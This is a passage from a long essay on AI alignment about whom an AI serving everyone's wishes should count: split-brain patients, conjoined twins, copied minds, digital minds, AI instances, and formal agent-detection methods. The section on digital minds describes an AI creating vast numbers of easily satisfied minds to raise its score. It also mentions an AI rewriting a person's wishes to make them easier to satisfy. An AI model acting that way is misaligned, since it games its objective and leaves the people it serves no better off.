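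A defender of preferences can reply that this only postpones the difficulty, because an assistant that respects Leo's values must still work out which of his acts express those values and which express his fears. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that assistants must still learn each user's preferences, and that reward functions suit narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade one value against another. The defender could add that reward functions can include reasons too, for example by assigning value to avoiding needles rather than to refusing injections. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would probably answer that the more a function can express, the more explanations fit the same behaviour.

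The two sides therefore disagree more about what to do with the results of studying people's preferences than about whether to study them. One clear advantage of setting a standard for the role is that people can decide openly, before anyone meets Leo, what an assistant should do when it can't tell what he wants. But only people who can negotiate will have a direct say in that standard. Somebody else will have to speak for infants, Margo and patients like S, even though the standard will also apply to assistants that deal with them.

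## Divided brains, conjoined twins and copied minds

Leo, Margo and S are hard cases because it is unclear what one person wants. Sometimes it is also unclear how many people there are, so a designer who wants to give everyone an equal say doesn't know how many people to count.

### What the hands and the voice answered

The *corpus callosum* is a band of about 250 million nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Surgeons occasionally cut it to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading between them. People argued about the effects long before anyone tried it. *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (Schechter, 2018) recounts that Gustav Fechner predicted in 1860 that the cut would turn one self into two, as happens when someone cuts a worm in half. The psychologist William McDougall was so sure his mind would stay whole that he asked a colleague to perform the cut if he ever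 became incurably ill, but the operation never took place.

When a surgeon began operating on people with epilepsy, around 1940, examiners found almost no change in their behaviour. Clear effects appeared only in the 1960s, when experimenters worked out how to send information to one hemisphere at a time. Visual information from the left of where a person is looking goes to the right hemisphere, which mostly controls the left hand. Information from the right goes to the left hemisphere, which mostly controls the right hand and usually controls speech.

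De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, describe the classic results. Patients easily named a picture flashed on the right. When a picture was flashed on the left, they said they had seen nothing, but their left hand could pick out the matching object. After the word "Texas" appeared on the left, a patient called Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand without knowing why.

Touch gives similar results. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports the psychologist Michael Miller's example of a patient who holds a comb in his left hand with his eyes closed. He can't say what it is, but when asked to use it, he combs his hair. The hands can also interfere with each other. The philosopher Thomas Nagel described patients who saw "pencil" on the left and "toothbrush" on the right, then felt for the objects behind a screen. The right hand would pick up and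 discard the pencil while the left hand was still searching for it.

These results suggest that the operation produces two people, only one of whom can talk. But outside the laboratory the patients behave much like anyone else, and they say they feel unchanged.

### Findings that complicate the picture

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness*, tested two patients and confirmed that they could not compare a shape on the left with one on the right. But the patients could report when something appeared anywhere in their field of view, and often where and what it was. They did about equally well whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or the voice, even when they were confident of their answers. The researchers concluded that the operation splits perception but leaves one conscious person.

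Michael Gazzaniga, who ran many of the original experiments, disagreed in a paper he co-wrote, *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018). He and his colleagues point out that each hemisphere has some control over both arms, and that uncut connections deeper in the brain may carry rough information about location. The hemispheres may also signal to each other through tiny movements of the eyes or face, which they call *cross-cueing*. One patient, LB, could name numbers from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but he took longer for larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until a number "stood out".

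Volz and colleagues also describe a patient, JW, who was shown two words on opposite sides. After "bow" and "arrow", his left hand drew a bow and arrow, as if one mind had combined the words. After "hot" and "dog", however, he drew a fire with a dog on top, and never a hot dog. The two groups also describe the 2017 results differently. Volz and colleagues say that in the crucial condition a patient could report where something was but not what it was.

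*Visual integration across fixation* (Pinto, Villa and colleagues, 2023) later reported that one patient's automatic processing of shapes on the two sides seemed split, while his deliberate judgments seemed unified. In de Haan and colleagues' review, members of both camps had already agreed that the evidence can't show whether these patients have one consciousness or two.

The review proposes a better test, in which a patient would choose one of four options by imagining the activity assigned to it, much as some unresponsive patients imagine tennis. A scanner would read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If both sides chose at random, they would agree ten times in a row about once in a million attempts (¼ to the power of 10). Consistent disagreement would be strong evidence for two choosers, but consistent agreement would be weaker evidence for one, because two minds that have shared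 a life might like the same things.

The number of minds may also depend on very little tissue. Fernandez describes a patient whose surgeon had to stop with about a centimetre of the band uncut. Six years later, Miller's team found no signs of disconnection, and the two sides of his brain were fully synchronized. This is only one patient, and his brain may have reorganized since the operation. But if a complete cut creates a second voter, he has one vote instead of two because that centimetre was left uncut.

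### One person, two subjects, or no definite number

Nagel argued in 1971 that split-brain patients can't be said to have any whole number of minds, because they are too coordinated in daily life to have two and too divided in experiments to have one. Polcyn writes in *Split Brains* that the philosopher Derek Parfit also thought there was no answer to how many minds they have.

Schechter thinks a split-brain patient contains two subjects of experience but is one person. Godfrey-Smith, in a review called *Self-Consciousness and 'Split' Brains*, describes what he considers a good argument for two subjects. In some experiments, a patient's left hand tried to write the answer on the back of the right hand, and an experimenter had to say "Don't write!" The movement could be compulsive, but it looks like an attempt to pass on a message, since the speaking side of the brain can feel writing on the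 right hand and so get the answer that way.

Schechter argues that a split-brain patient is one person, based on how the two sides think of themselves. According to a blog post about Schechter's book, *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, the speaking side may ask "Why did I do that?" about something the left hand did, but it never says that somebody else did it. Neither side seems to recognize the other as a separate individual.

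A third possibility is *partial unity*. A patient might, for example, experience her mood together with what she sees on the left and together with what she sees on the right, but never experience the two sights together. In support of this, a distressing picture that reaches only the right hemisphere seems to upset the side that talks. Schechter replies that one subject's distress could cause separate distress in the other.

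Her view is useful to a designer because it separates being able to be harmed from having a say. If two subjects feel the same headache, there may be twice as much pain to relieve but still only one person to consult. Extrapolation might remove some of the conflict between the two sides, since "knowing more" would include knowing what the other side had seen. It would not remove a conflict that comes from different desires, as in patients who reach for one piece of clothing while their other hand grabs something they don't want to wear.

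### The Hogan twins and dissociative identity disorder

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, present the opposite problem, because they are two people whose brains are connected. They are joined at the head, and scans show a bridge of tissue between their thalami, which relay most sensory signals to the rest of the brain.

Much less is certain about what crosses the bridge. Susan Dominus reported in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2011 that Krista liked ketchup and Tatiana didn't, and that Tatiana would try to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it. Their neurosurgeon had also covered one twin's eyes, shone a light into the other's, and recorded a response from the brain of the twin whose eyes were covered. He did not publish the test, and recordings from the scalp are an imprecise guide to activity deep in the brain. A later documentary reported that each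 twin could move some of the other's limbs. It would take controlled experiments to establish how much they share.

Even if all the reports are true, there are good reasons to count the twins as two people. They have different tastes, and each can object to what the other does. But shared sensation makes it harder to tell whom a wish is about. When Dave wanted to crack his knuckles, an AI could leave the decision to him because the wish was about him. Krista's wish for ketchup is also about what Tatiana will taste, so giving each twin control over her own life doesn't settle whether to grant it.

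In *dissociative identity disorder*, one person has two or more distinct personality states, often with gaps in memory between them. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* contrasts this with split-brain patients, who experience a disobedient hand as an annoying fault in their movements and not as another personality. The personality states may want different things. Giving each state a vote could let a diagnosis change the result of an election, so one vote per person seems right. The designer still has to decide whether to extrapolate the person's wishes from whichever state is present at the time or from all of them. Some people with the disorder want their states to merge and others don't, so a designer who assumes the states should merge is favoring the first group.

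### Parfit's division

Parfit sharpened the counting problem with a thought experiment in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose each half of your brain could support your memories and character on its own. If surgeons moved one half into a new body and destroyed the other, you would probably think you had survived, since people do survive the loss of a hemisphere. Now suppose they move each half into a different body, and two people wake up who both remember being you.

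You can't be both of them, because they are two different people who may never meet again. Saying that you are only one of them would be arbitrary. If you are neither, you have not survived, even though either half of the operation would have saved you if the other had failed. Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure. He concludes that what matters in survival is having someone in the future who is connected to you by memory, character and intention, rather than identity. After the operation, two people are connected to you in this way.

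This may comfort someone facing the operation, but it doesn't help anyone running an election, because one voter before the operation becomes two plausible claimants afterwards. Surgeons can't yet perform the operation, but software is much easier to copy.

### Voting by copying

In *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, Wei Dai (2010) imagines an institute in 2045 that is about to start an AI to carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), with equal weight for every human. The institute's rival, Dr. Evil, can scan his brain and run the scan as software. He has room to store only a few hundred different minds, but a trillion nearly identical copies compress to little more than the size of one. He gives each copy a unique experience in case the AI ignores exact duplicates. If the AI counted all trillion copies as people, the other 8 billion people would have about 0.8% of the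 total weight.

Some readers thought the plan would fail because, if Dr. Evil wants to rule the world, each copy will want to rule it personally, and nearly all the others will object. Other readers hoped that even his extrapolated volition would be fairly kind. But neither reply helps against someone whose copies want the same thing for everybody, such as a world under one religion.

The exploit also works on a small scale. Ten people vote on a dam, six in favour and four against. Ivan, one of the four, makes three copies of himself, and the dam now loses seven to six. Suppose that forty years later Ivan still opposes the dam, but his copies have led separate lives and all come to support it. The result then depends on how the procedure counts Ivan and his copies.

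| Rule | For and against, just after copying | For and against, forty years later |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for each mind | 6–7 | 9–4 |
| One vote per lineage, decided by its majority | 6–4 | 7–3 |
| Only minds that existed before a freeze date | 6–4 | 6–4 |
| Copies gain votes as they diverge | 6–4 | 9–4 |

*One vote per lineage* treats Ivan and his copies as a single voter. It stops the exploit, but after forty years it makes four people with separate lives and opinions share a vote because they have the same past. It also needs reliable records, because a copy who hides his origin looks like a stranger who happens to agree with Ivan. Defenders of the rule also have to explain why identical twins, who come from one embryo, don't share a vote. The natural answer is that the twins had no mind before they separated, so a lineage must begin with a mind and not a body.

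A *freeze date* is simpler, but somebody has to choose the date. One reader suggested using the time when the idea of CEV first appeared, before anyone had a reason to cheat. That was 2004, so nobody under 22 today would count. Another asked why the population of 2000 should be fairer than that of 1900, since some groups grew faster than others in between. A freeze date also doesn't correct for earlier killings. If Ivan murders three supporters of the dam before the date, the dam loses by four to three. When someone suggested that deliberate changes in population shouldn't count, a reader pointed out that nobody proposes adding votes for the Carthaginians whom Rome wiped out.

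Letting copies gain votes as they *diverge* seems fairest to the copies, but the result depends on how the designer measures divergence. One reader proposed counting hours of unique experience. If a full vote takes 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, a copy with one new hour gets 1/300,000 of a vote. Ten trillion clones with an hour each would then have about as much weight as 33 million people, too little to outvote humanity, though the reader worried that they could. Speed is a bigger threat, because fast copies accumulate hours sooner. Ivan's side ties when each of his three copies has two-thirds of a vote, which takes 200,000 hours. Copies running a thousand times faster than a human brain would reach that total in a little over eight days.

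Measuring divergence by differences in values instead would penalize people for agreeing. In another proposal from the discussion, the first mind with a given goal counts fully, the next counts for 1/10, the next for 1/100, and so on. However many copies Dr. Evil made, together they would never count for more than 10/9 of a vote. But if the rule applied to everyone, the original six supporters of the dam would have 1.11111 votes and the four opponents 1.111, and a large religion would have barely more influence than one person whose goal nobody else shared.

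Another option is to start with people whose inclusion nobody disputes and let their extrapolated volition decide whom to add. Yudkowsky hoped an initial dynamic would correct itself this way, and the approach would probably keep Dr. Evil's copies out. But one reader who supported it also wanted to leave out people conceived by IVF at first, to be safe. Another reader objected that excluding them would encourage prejudice.

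Dai suspected that the real mistake was basing ethics on adding up preferences, and he meant the story mainly as evidence for this, not as a problem to patch. One reader wondered whether ethics should stop relying on the concept of an individual altogether. That would remove the exploit, but also the usual objection to letting copies of Ivan outvote his neighbours, which is that the neighbours outnumber him.

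### Minds made to be satisfied

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider what would happen if digital minds had moral claims of their own. Such minds might copy themselves quickly, run faster than people and need few resources. Designers could give them preferences that are very easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom call beings that gain far more than humans from the same resources *super-beneficiaries*. If the aim is to do the most good with those resources, super-beneficiaries could have a claim to nearly all of them, even if nobody created these beings to cheat.

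An AI could also create such minds to improve its own results. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret warns that an AI that serves whoever exists after it has acted could make vast numbers of minds that are easy to satisfy. Suppose it tries to maximize the share of minds that get what they want, and half of the 8 billion people alive are satisfied. It could create 792 billion digital minds whose only wish is for a certain light to stay on, and leave the light on. The share would rise from 50% to 99.5% without making any human better off.

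This resembles the AI that gave Bob new wishes because they were easier to satisfy, except that here the old wishes remain but are outnumbered. Counting only the minds that existed before the AI acted would remove the incentive to create new ones. But it would also leave the new minds unprotected, and Moret argues that protection for beings who can suffer should not depend on how much humans care about them. A designer could treat the new minds as moral patients by forbidding the AI to make them suffer, but not let their satisfaction improve its score, so that the AI isn't rewarded for creating them.

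### Counting present AI systems

Current AI systems are already easy to copy, whether or not they have minds. Suppose a company runs one language model on 1,000 servers, and the model holds a million conversations, playing either a tutor or a travel agent in each. The number of AIs could be one, two, 1,000 or a million, depending on whether we count models, characters, servers or conversations.

| What counts as one AI | Number | When it ends |
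|---|---|---|
| The weights, the numbers the model learned in training | 1 | The company deletes every copy of the file |
| A running instance on a server | 1,000 | The server stops running the model |
| A conversation | 1,000,000 | Nobody can continue it |
| A character | 2 | No system plays it any more |

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers considers what a user is talking to. The weights are a poor candidate, because the same weights can generate advice to buy a house for one user and advice against it for another at the same time. A server is also a poor candidate, because it may handle many conversations at once, and successive messages in one conversation may go to different servers. Chalmers favours something closer to the conversation, which has a continuous record of what both sides have said. He describes its states as "quasi-beliefs"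 and "quasi-desires", which leaves open whether anything is conscious.

A conversation can split, however, because many chatbots let a user edit an old message and continue from there while keeping the original version. Both branches then have the same past, as in Parfit's operation. Treating the character as the individual avoids this problem, because the same tutor can appear in both branches. But a character can outlast the weights if the company gives its name and manner to a new model, which may have different opinions.

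If a designer consulted AI systems about their preferences and counted each conversation as a separate agent, anyone with an account could carry out Dr. Evil's plan. A user could open 10,000 conversations, steer each toward the same opinion and collect 10,000 votes. Counting each set of weights as one agent would prevent this, but the model might give different answers in different conversations, and someone would have to decide which answer was its own.

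The question becomes more practical in liability cases, where a court needs to know which agent caused a loss and who should pay. In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib distinguish two kinds of identity that the law might need. A *thin* identity ties each agent's actions to a responsible human or company. A *thick* identity picks out an AI with fairly stable goals that might respond to penalties. They propose a new kind of legal entity for AI agents, similar to a corporation, that could own property and pay damages.

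This approach lets victims be compensated without first settling what an AI really is. If a firm registers 1,000 shopping agents as one entity, and one of them orders the wrong medicine, the entity pays. Registration would also make it harder for an agent to escape a debt by copying itself and abandoning the copy that owes the money. But the firm could have registered the same agents as ten entities or a thousand, so an AI serving everyone's wishes can't use the register to decide how many of them, if any, to count.

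## Algorithms that locate an agent's boundary

An AI could perhaps find the individuals itself from a description of the world with no labels such as "person" or "company", instead of relying on a legal register. Several researchers have tried to define an agent precisely enough for this. Most wanted to explain living things or to spot dangerous goals in AI systems, not to decide whose wishes count, so their definitions may not pick out the beings a designer wants to serve.

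### Markov blankets

One approach looks for a layer that separates an inside from an outside. Two things are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once you know the third, learning about one of them gives you no further information about the other. *Markov Blankets in the Brain* (2020) expresses this as a product of probabilities. X and Y are conditionally independent given B when

P(X, Y | B) = P(X | B) × P(Y | B)

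The simplest case is a chain in which X affects Y only through B. Let X be a nursery's temperature, B an infant's skin temperature, and Y whether the infant feels uncomfortable. Suppose the room is equally likely to be cold or warm, and the skin matches the room 80% of the time. The infant feels uncomfortable 90% of the time when its skin is cold and 10% of the time when its skin is warm. Knowing the room's temperature helps a parent who hasn't touched the infant predict discomfort, because the chance of discomfort is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 in a cold room and 0.26 in a warm one. Once the parent knows that the skin is cold, the chance is 0.9 whether the room is cold or warm.

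This doesn't depend on the numbers. In any such chain,

P(X, B, Y) = P(X) × P(B | X) × P(Y | B)

Dividing both sides by P(B) turns P(X) × P(B | X) into P(X | B), which gives the product above.

The skin in this example is a *Markov blanket*, a term introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl in 1988. In a larger network, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement, movement or a power surge can set off the alarm, and the neighbours may phone if they hear it. The blanket of the movement is the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because, if the alarm has gone off, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely. The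 neighbours' calls are outside the blanket because they add no information about movement once you know whether the alarm went off.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that living things have blankets of this kind, such as the membrane of a cell. This is part of his *free energy principle*, the idea that, roughly, living things survive by keeping down a measure of how badly they predict what they sense. In a 2013 simulation that Bruineberg and colleagues examine, particles moved through a thick fluid and affected their neighbours through short-range forces. Friston recorded which particles influenced which others electrochemically, took the eight most densely connected as the inside, and traced their blanket. He divided the blanket into *sensory* states, which the outside affects directly, and the remaining *active* states. On a map of the fluid, the blanket surrounded the inside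 much as a membrane surrounds a cell.

Newer programs don't need a person to specify what is inside the boundary. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) describes one that labels each part of a scene as object, boundary or environment. The labels can change over time, so the program can follow something that moves or exchanges matter with its surroundings, as a body does.

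*Design, Cups, and Blankets. A Free-Energy-Principle-Based Approach to Product Design* (2026) applies this program to a cup. The program assumes that the next state of the inside depends only on the current states of the inside and the boundary, and likewise for the environment. It adjusts which parts it labels as inside, boundary or environment, and how strongly they influence each other, to fit the data as well as possible. The resulting boundary, or blanket, is the surface of the cup. The program has no guidance about what the blanket means, so its output would not distinguish a cup from an infant.

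### Blankets in the wrong places

Many other things that aren't agents have blankets too. Some defenders would count only the blankets of systems that minimize free energy, but Bruineberg and colleagues point out that this excludes very little. Researchers have analysed the Earth's climate in these terms, as well as the Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates an engine's speed.

Blankets also nest inside one another. According to *The inner screen model of consciousness* (2023), they occur at many scales, and even a single neuron can have its own. Two systems together have a joint blanket, made of the parts of their separate blankets that still face their shared surroundings. A program that counted every blanket as an individual would therefore count a woman as one individual, each of her neurons as another, and perhaps the woman and her husband together as another.

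A blanket can also include things that nobody would consider part of the individual. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spine fire and the leg kicks. The patient can also kick on purpose, by sending a command from the brain to the same neurons. If a program treats that command as the inside, the blanket includes the neurons, because the command affects them, and the hammer, because it affects them too. In Friston's scheme, the hammer becomes one of the patient's sensory states. Treating the neurons as the inside doesn't help, because the blanket then includes anyone who might move the leg by kicking it.

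A more detailed model, with the tendon between the hammer and the neurons, would put the hammer outside the patient's boundary. The boundary therefore depends on how much detail the modeller includes, and a still more detailed model could always include a cause closer to the brain. Friston's simulation involved similar choices. He counted electrochemical influences but not the ordinary physical forces between the particles, and a different cut-off would have put more or fewer than eight particles inside. Bruineberg and colleagues compare blankets to the contour lines on a map, which help people read the map but aren't there on the mountain. They think that treating a blanket as a real boundary takes further philosophical assumptions, which supporters of that view rarely state.

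In *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021) replies that the blankets in Pearl's networks and in Friston's living systems are the same mathematical object in two settings, just as 1 is the same number whether we treat it as a whole number or a real number. He accepts that a blanket is part of a scientist's model, but says that scientists can test models of a boundary against evidence and improve them. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) take a middle position, seeing a continuum between treating blankets as useful tools and treating them as real.

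Ramstead's reply is a reasonable defence of blankets in biology, where one scientist may study cells and another herds, but it doesn't help much with counting. Evidence can show that one model of an infant's boundary is better than another, but not that we should count the infant instead of its cells. Ramstead (2022) makes this problem worse in *One person's modus ponens*. In answer to critics who say that some interesting systems have no blanket, he says that essentially all systems have one as the number of variables grows, if we include "soft" blankets that leak a little.

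### Systems that would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets prices to maximize profit would choose different ones if it learned that its customers cared more about price.

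The main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose only 75% of the time and slides to the opposite one otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If a researcher changes the setup so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, going right succeeds 30% of the time and going left 70%. A mouse that learns about the change and starts going left is an agent.

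The researcher has to change the rule for where the cheese goes, and keep it changed long enough for the mouse to learn. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has formed its habits, would not test whether the mouse adapts. Further experiments show what the mouse wants. Suppose the researcher makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

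A thermostat fails this test. Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns the heater on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves the heater on. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built the thermostat to turn the heater on when the room got hot. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat alone isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

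They reach a similar conclusion about programs trained by *reinforcement learning*, which means learning by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Suppose engineers train a program to steer a robot, stop the training, and then swap the left and right controls. The program will keep steering as before, although training it with the controls already swapped would have produced a different program. The training process is therefore an agent, but the finished program generally isn't. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition for AI systems and calls it functional, meaning that it concerns what a system does and not whether it has experiences.

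The test needs data from experiments, since it depends on how a system responds to changes. In the simplest procedure, researchers take each pair of variables, hold everything else fixed, vary one and see whether the other changes. They also do this for the rule behind each variable, so the mouse's choice, position and reward make six items, or 30 ordered pairs. A model of a person with 100 variables would have 200 items and 39,800 pairs, although faster procedures exist. Checking whether someone has changed a habit can also take many trials. This may be practical in a simulation, but nobody could run thousands of these experiments on a living person. The proof that the method works also assumes that agents always respond in the best possible way, so it doesn't cover Leo if he panics at the needle.

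*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of a system's behaviour using only observations. A *device* explanation gives a rule for turning inputs into outputs, while an *agent* explanation gives a goal that the system pursues. Suppose, as a simplified example, that an object reaches ten two-way junctions and turns toward a charging point each time. If the device explanation is that it turns at random, the probability of this is 1/1,024. If the agent explanation is that it heads for the charger 90% of the time, the probability is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the agent explanation is now about 357 times as likely as the device explanation.

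But if the charger was always on the left, a device that always turns left would fit too. Kenton and colleagues object that a method based only on actual behaviour may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent, because the rock does exactly what an agent trying to block the pipe would do. They add that when a system has very few possible behaviours, a description of its goal is no shorter than a list of what it does.

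Kenton and colleagues' method can also miscount agents. A common design for learning systems has one part that chooses actions and another that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The method finds two agents with different goals in a detailed model of such a system, but only one in a coarser model. It also counts a person and a robot that share a goal as one agent, because it groups decisions by the goals they serve. The researchers hope to fix this, perhaps by considering what each agent can remember. Until then, it would be hard to use the method to tell an AI that had completely adopted its user's wishes apart from the user.

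### Boundaries and precursors

Two proposals from 2022 come from researchers who had AI alignment in mind. In a series of online essays about boundaries, Andrew Critch builds on Markov blankets. He divides the world into the inside of a living system, its environment, and a boundary with a *passive* part that takes things in and an *active* part that acts on the environment. He measures how much information crosses the boundary without going through these parts. If a coin toss outside determines something inside and the boundary carries no trace of it, one bit has leaked in. Real boundaries leak, so having a boundary is a matter of degree. Critch applies the idea to cells, people, groups and nations.

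Boundaries also matter morally, because they help to mark what each system gets to control. Some alignment researchers hope that an AI could avoid a great deal of harm by not crossing boundaries without permission. Such an AI wouldn't need to know Leo's reward function to leave his arm alone. The rule suits an infant much less well, because its parents cross its boundary all day to feed and wash it, and it can't give them permission.

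In Vanessa Kosoy's proposal, PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), the AI searches its model of the universe for *precursors*, which are agents that could have prevented it from running by acting differently. It then works out which precursors are its users and helps them get what they value. To find out what a precursor values, it looks for a simple goal that the precursor achieves unusually well. Suppose only one in 1,000 randomly chosen policies would do as well as the precursor by goal A, while one in two would do as well by goal B. If the goals are equally simple, A is 500 times as likely. Under this rule, the perfectly mistaken Leo is very unlikely, because almost any policy would serve his supposed wishes better than his own does.

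Under this definition, whether a being counts depends on its place in the AI's history. A programmer is clearly a precursor, and perhaps a neighbour who could have cut off the laboratory's electricity is too. An infant born the day after the AI starts is not, so the AI would help the infant only if the AI's users wanted that. Nobody could carry out the proposal exactly, because it relies on a measure of simplicity that no computer can calculate in general.

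### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether something is an agent always depends on choices an observer makes first. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Applying each condition requires a choice, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

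Where an agent's boundary lies can depend on the purpose of the description. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holding a stick may be using it to feel the way or to hit something, and for some purposes the stick is best treated as part of the person. The source of action depends on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Their method identifies the blueprint for a thermometer as a decision if the model includes it, and otherwise identifies the thermometer as the decision.

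Any behaviour fits many goals, as with Leo's refusals, so an observer also has to choose which goals count as meaningful. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could be said to have that goal. The observer must also choose what kind of change counts as adaptation. If a user tells a chatbot that two of its tools have swapped functions, the chatbot may use them correctly from then on without being retrained. One observer could say it has adapted, and another that it has applied the same fixed policy to a new input. On the first view, a finished chatbot might pass Kenton and colleagues' test after all.

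Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary but don't prove this formally, and the word may be too strong, since they also suggest that scientists could prefer frames that predict behaviour well. For an awake adult, most such frames will probably identify one agent with a boundary near the skin, so it hardly matters which one a designer picks. The choice matters much more in cases where useful frames disagree.

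### An infant, a sleeper, a company and a pregnant woman

The table applies each definition to four cases. The entries are inferences from the definitions, not results of experiments.

| Definition | Six-month-old infant | Sleeping adult | Company with 50 staff | Pregnant woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov blankets | One, plus its cells | One, plus her cells | One, plus 50 people and their cells | One or two, plus cells |
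| Kenton and colleagues' causal test | One for simple actions, none for most others | None tonight, one over a week | 51, or one if all share a goal | Probably one |
| Orseau and colleagues' comparison | An agent in some of its behaviour | Probably a device | An agent if profit explains its choices | One agent |
| Critch's boundaries | One | One | One with a leaky boundary, plus its staff | Probably two, one inside the other |
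| Kosoy's precursors | One if it could have stopped the AI | One if she could have stopped the AI | Perhaps one, plus any staff who could have stopped the AI | One if she could have stopped the AI |

To run the causal test on the infant, researchers could tie a ribbon from its foot to a mobile above the cot, so that kicking moves the mobile. The infant passes if it kicks more while the ribbon is attached and less after they cut the ribbon. But it won't respond to a change in how votes affect taxes. The infant is therefore an agent in a model of kicks and mobiles, but not in a model of an election. A designer who gave standing only to agents in the election model would leave out the infant, even though the election affects it.

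The test's result for a sleeping adult depends on the time period. If researchers change the effects of her actions at midnight and change them back at six, she does nothing differently, and the test finds no agent. If they tell her on Monday that her alarm clock will run an hour slow all week, she will set it differently, and the test finds an agent. Nobody thinks people lose their standing when they fall asleep, so a designer would need to choose a period long enough to include time awake. But if a patient like S is never aware again, the test finds no agent over any period, although other people could still wrong her.

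The causal test can find too many individuals in the company or too few. The company passes the test because it would change its prices if its customers changed. Its 50 employees also pass, which makes 51 agents. If the AI gave each agent a say, the people who run the company would influence the result twice, like the guardian who votes for herself and for a care-home resident. If everyone at the company worked only for its profit, the test would merge them into one agent, and the 50 people would share one say.

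The number of agents in the case of the pregnant woman depends on the definition. Bruineberg and colleagues mention work that uses blankets to study how two bodies share a space during pregnancy. A program might find one blanket around the woman and another around the fetus, or only the first if its data came from outside her body. The causal test would probably find only the woman, because a fetus has few actions whose effects it could learn. Neither count would settle a disagreement about abortion, because people who agree about what separates the fetus from the woman and what it can do can still disagree about whether those facts give it a claim on other people. A designer who used either count to decide who matters would be taking a side in that disagreement.

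## Animals, the dead and people not yet born

In CEV, whether an AI should take pigs' wishes into account depends on the *extrapolation base*, the set of beings whose volitions the AI extrapolates and combines. A program that could identify every pig in a barn as a separate individual would not determine whether pigs belong in that set. Yudkowsky proposed including all humans alive when the AI starts. A pig outside the base may still be treated well, but only if enough of the people in it care about pigs.

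### The case for living humans

On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. One is that if including them were a mistake, it could be permanent, presumably because the mammals could then vote to stay in. He thinks leaving them out is safer because, if mammals ought to have a say, humans who knew more and thought for longer would realize it, and their extrapolated volitions would add them.

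He also argues that even if mammals deserve protection, their extrapolated wishes might be very strange. Nobody knows what a rat would want if it knew more and thought faster. In his example, the animals outvote the humans and choose a world where they rule as godlike emperors over other, suffering animals.

Yudkowsky's remaining reason is fairness between people. Suppose everyone has 10 points of influence over the future, and each animal lover must use 8 of them to protect animals. The animal lovers have 2 points left for everything else, while their neighbours still have 10. Giving animals their own votes would let the animal lovers keep those 8 points, but the neighbours could fairly complain that the programmers had taken sides. Yudkowsky expects even a small group of animal lovers to succeed, because most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence could give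 them so much else.

Yudkowsky recognizes that the people who build the AI could also use the first two arguments to leave out the rest of humanity. They could argue that including everyone might be a mistake, that their own volitions could add other people later, and that strangers' extrapolated wishes might be horrible. Only the argument from fairness distinguishes other people from pigs, because other people can withdraw their support or fight for control of the AI.

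Yudkowsky worries that most extrapolated humans might let people create artificial beings and hurt them, so he suggests a check. The AI would work out a recommendation from everyone's combined volition, then use the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors to approve or reject it. If the recommendation was rejected, the AI would start again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. After a second rejection, it would shut down.

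A designer could include animals in the base and run the same check, and the contributors could then reject rule by the godlike rats. Yudkowsky considers this too, and answers that animals are not sponsoring the project, allowing it to go ahead, or likely to get angry with people who try to take over the world. His answer is about animals' lack of power, so the strangeness of their wishes matters less than it first seemed.

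### The powerless and the dead

Some people can't sponsor an AI project, including young children, tribes that have never heard of AI, and cryonics patients, whose bodies or heads are in cold storage in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Yudkowsky includes all of them, as long as the cryonics patients are retrievable. He thinks the builders would be jerks if they ignored living people who are powerless. He also thinks that these people will live in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might take offence if they were left out, and that including them keeps the boundary of who counts simple.

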